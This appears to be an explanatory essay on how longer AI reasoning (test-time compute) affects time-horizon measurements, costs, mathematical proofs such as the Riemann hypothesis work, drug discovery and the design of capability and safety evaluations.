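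Of Brown's examples, developing the drug and the battery depends most on this kind of judgment, because much of the work is choosing which idea to pursue.

#### Naam's argument

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than METR's graph suggests. Faisal reports that Naam estimated the time horizon at an 80% success rate to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI conceded the general point in a blog post that week, which, according to Faisal, reported that its models did worse on the work its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

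The size of the gap is less certain. Naam estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than comparing the companies' figures directly with METR's measurements. His largest ratios, 133 and 177, rest on an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, but METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and earlier models' were about a fifth, so METR's result probably corresponds to an 80% horizon of three to six hours. That is still a large gap, about 10 to 40 times the companies' figures.

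Familiarity with the work could explain much of the difference. METR times people who are new to a project, because an agent is new to it too. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths reflect the pace of employees who know the code, a 16-minute job by their measure might take anywhere from 80 minutes to nearly five hours by METR's.

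Naam lists three replies from critics: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The third could greatly lower horizons measured at an 80% success rate. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even the most capable model could complete at most 80% of the shortest ones, so its 80% horizon would be close to zero. None of the three replies explains why OpenAI's own comparison gives a result in the same direction as Naam's. The safest reading is that METR's horizons describe well-specified work for a newcomer, and that horizons for an employee's ordinary work are much shorter.

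### Brown's ladder

Brown's estimates of human solving times, which 许 reported, form a similar scale for mathematics. Its levels are five seconds for a grade-school problem, one minute, ten minutes, and 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. OpenAI's experimental model reached the 100-minute level in July 2025. METR's best estimates for software were then between two and four hours, so the two scales agreed fairly well.

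METR's time horizons are much less useful for a Millennium Prize problem, because nobody can time a person on a problem that no person has solved. Suppose, for illustration, that Navier–Stokes would have taken a mathematician 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. That is 6,000 times as long as an Olympiad problem, or between 12 and 13 doublings. Starting from July 2025, a doubling time of seven months puts the solution in late 2032 and one of 3.6 months puts it in spring 2029, but OpenAI's agents finished in September 2026.

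Such an extrapolation could give a date that is years too late, partly because the size of the run, the steering by OpenAI's researchers and the earlier human work all helped the agents. A time horizon is also the length of task that a model completes half the time, while OpenAI set its agents on every open Millennium problem and needed only one success. With a horizon of 27 hours and a *β* of 1, METR's formula gives a 0.3% chance of success on a 10,000-hour task. A task that long is far outside the range of METR's tasks, so the exact figure means little, but a company that can afford thousands of varied attempts can succeed even if each one has a low chance.

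## What has longer thinking cost, and what has it achieved?

Brown's post suggested that some answers would justify a very high price. That is only true if spending more keeps producing better answers, and OpenAI's launch plot showed this for a single high-school contest. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this much more broadly by giving recent models a range of token budgets and recording how their success changed.

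| Tasks | Change in budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million tokens | About 25% better |
| Difficult academic questions | 1 million to 5 million tokens | About 22% better |
| Short cybersecurity challenges | Beyond 10 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved only at this level |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | Beyond the usual budget | No gain |

On the cybersecurity challenges, the newest models were still improving at more than 100 million tokens. AISI also estimated time horizons for these tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased the best horizon about sevenfold, from about two hours to 14.

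Some of this gain comes from agents having enough tokens to finish the task, rather than from better thinking. A long task has more steps and each step takes tokens, so an agent with a small token budget runs out before it can succeed. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 tasks, and found that the number of tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take.

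It is unclear how steeply costs rise with task length. AISI writes that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. But it also reports that token use grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, or a little more slowly. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so proportional growth would put a week-long task in the millions of tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price behind Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes run, millions of tokens would cost hundreds of dollars and billions would cost at least $50,000.

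### Where extra thinking doesn't help

AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. That would explain the flat result on medical questions.

The way a developer uses the computation matters too. Brown's 2026 slides include Minerva, an older Google model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers had it attempt each problem many times and took its most common answer. The gains stopped before 100 attempts, because once the most common answer is clear, further attempts don't change it.

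Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) asked models simple questions that included distracting details. For example, they asked how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but added an irrelevant probability. Claude models made more mistakes the longer they reasoned. The researchers designed these questions to expose the weakness, so the results don't show how often it matters in ordinary use.

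Brown found another limit in his own field. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that recent models had made the poker algorithms from his doctorate about 1,000 times faster. The models failed when he asked them for a better algorithm than anyone had published, even with a lot of time. He expected this to change as models improved.

### Brown's two obstacles

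In June 2025, an interviewer on the Latent Space podcast asked Brown what the reason might be if test-time compute stopped growing by 2030. He named expense and waiting time.

#### Expense

The price of a given result seems to have fallen quickly. In the weeks before the No Priors interview, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Brown called the cost "dirt cheap". Other people then got the same disproof from GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, by having it list possible approaches and explore the promising ones. Brown guessed that an automated version of this process would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000.

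He also guessed that, at least in some cases, the cost of such a result falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model. In his slides, he suggests that an ability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, which would take four tenfold cuts. These are rough guesses, and the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed.

Part of the saving comes from better thinking rather than cheaper tokens. Brown told Latent Space that o3 didn't think for radically longer than o1-preview but was much better. At their highest settings, GPT-5.5 thought for less time than GPT-5.4.

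However, the most ambitious runs have become far more expensive. At public prices, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost more than six times the prize for solving the problem. Test-time compute has kept growing despite the expense, but only organizations that can spend millions of dollars on one question can do the largest runs.

#### Waiting

Brown's second worry was that long runs would slow research. In the two months between models, a laboratory can run about 480 three-hour experiments one after another, but only two that take three weeks. It can run others in parallel, but researchers often need one result before designing the next experiment. Brown called this the strongest case for expecting AI to take a long time.

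Longer thinking hasn't visibly slowed progress so far, since the time horizons METR measures have kept growing quickly. Running agents in parallel has shortened some waits, and researchers avoid others. Brown told the No Priors podcast that waiting a week for a reply isn't practical and that people do better by exchanging quick messages with a model.

Long runs are already slowing down testing. When OpenAI released /goal, a command that keeps a model working toward a stated aim, some users' runs took more than a week. According to Brown, people needed that week to realize how useful the command was. He gave no details of those runs, so Cursor's is still the longest documented example. He also thinks an overnight "intelligence explosion" is unlikely because models need long runs to do their best work.

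### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions.

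#### From August to November

The Riemann hypothesis states that every "nontrivial zero" of the zeta function lies on a particular line. In August, three months after Claude had failed to prove it, a research version of Claude made progress on the proportion of zeros on that line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stressed that Claude had not proved the hypothesis. Claude used 31 million output tokens over two sessions. All 650 ideas from the first session failed, and in the second it coordinated about 60 agents.

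OpenAI then published hundreds of mathematical results in October, including one on the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). He predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the timeline in Alpöge's announcement. The timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result on the "Stepanov determinant" and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

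#### Who did what

Alpöge supplied the direction. In his announcement, he writes that he had the two of them combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He gives one example of Claude's contribution. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had found a way to prove an analogous statement about functions using multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from advanced number theory. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts if *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

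#### Checking and understanding the proof

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof.

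Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Claude's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it "slop", according to TechSpot. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it leaves 13 steps unproved and relies on the Lean code for them. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. Brown had asked what people would pay for a proof, and many mathematicians would say much of a proof's value lies in the explanation, which is still to come.

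#### How long did Claude think?

The 41 days would fit the "weeks" in Brown's post, but Alpöge and Claude worked together during that time, and nothing in Alpöge's account suggests that Claude worked without interruption. Alpöge chose the approach, and they had already been collaborating for months. Quanta Magazine contrasted this repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

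Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the cost or the number of tokens or agents involved, but the length of the proof gives a rough minimum. If a line of Lean averages ten tokens, writing 17 million lines once takes 170 million tokens. A single agent producing 100 tokens a second would need about 20 days, roughly half the period, so Claude probably worked as several agents in parallel. At $50 per million tokens, the writing would cost $8,500. The search for the argument probably cost far more.

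Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to a system working on one problem for weeks. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to turn the proof into 13 million lines of Lean, proving 30,300 smaller theorems in the process. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. If nobody steered the agents, this was a longer autonomous run than Cursor's, which lasted a week. But a proof had been known since the 1990s, so the task required sustained work more than discovery.

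### Drugs and batteries

Brown told Latent Space that waiting could be a particular problem in drug discovery, because researchers have to wait and see whether a drug extends human life without terrible side effects. He didn't think anyone had a perfect simulator of human biology, though he hoped AI models would help build one.

In 2026, Claude's protein-design project produced "binders", proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is an early step toward a medicine. The project is weak evidence for the value of long reasoning because much of the computing was probably not Claude's thinking. Nobody has yet shown that the proteins cure anything.

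AI shortens the early stages of drug development. ProMarket describes a case in which these stages took 18 months instead of the usual four to six years. They cost about $2.6 million, a thousandth of the roughly $2.6 billion it typically costs to bring a drug to market.

According to the blogger seongokryu, the drug company Exscientia has reached a development candidate in 12 to 15 months, against an industry average of four and a half years. It made 150 to 250 compounds instead of the usual 500 to 1,200. The time saved came mostly from choosing better compounds, not from making or testing each one faster. Brown's argument needs a small correction here, because thinking can make some experiments unnecessary even though it can't speed them up.

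That helps much less once trials begin. Suppose designing a drug takes four years and testing it in patients takes seven. Cutting design to one year reduces the total from 11 years to eight, but cutting it further, to a single day, saves only one more year. More drug candidates might not help either. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a promising drug to a pharmaceutical company and hearing that it already had more good ones than it could afford to pursue.

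Long reasoning has achieved even less for batteries than for drugs. No battery breakthrough of 2026 seems to have come from a model that reasoned for hours or days. Testing also delays new batteries, though less than it delays drugs. Developers have to build cells and charge them many times to learn how they age, but they don't need patients, so long reasoning could plausibly produce results sooner for batteries.

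### What this means for testing

If a model can do more with a larger token budget, a test with a small budget can underestimate it. One of AISI's tests is a simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none could.

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

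Brown thinks this is a serious problem for safety tests, which companies use to decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example. Brown's slides put the usual budget for such tests below $100, while a hostile government could easily spend $10 million. At $50 per million tokens, $10 million would buy 200 billion tokens, more than OpenAI's agents produced in the whole Navier–Stokes run. Limiting how much a model can spend on each question wouldn't solve this, because users can link many questions together, as Brown and his interviewer discussed with The Transcript Desk.

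In 2026 Brown proposed that developers stop publishing a single score for each benchmark and instead either state a budget with the score or plot the score against the tokens, money or time spent. He said on the No Priors podcast that the usual single-score table made GPT-5.5 look only a few points better than GPT-5.4, though it was far better for the same amount of thinking. For safety, he wants testers to measure performance up to a budget they can afford and use the trend to estimate performance at larger budgets. He made the same case to machine-learning researchers in a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. AISI already tests models at several budgets and is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

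METR (2026) partly agrees. It argues that a score at a fixed budget is good enough when performance levels off early, but less useful when performance keeps rising. Brown's curves would therefore add little on a test like HealthBench and a lot on cybersecurity.

Projection is the weaker part of the proposal. Averages over many tasks can rise smoothly even when success on a single task appears suddenly, as it did at 30 million tokens in "The Last Ones". That single task may be the one that matters for a safety test. Brown said there had been little research on such projections.

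Companies would also have to decide which budget to use when judging a model's danger. Someone with $10 million could hire experts instead of paying for tokens, so testers can't learn much from a model's score at that budget about how much danger the model adds unless they also know what the same money would buy without it.
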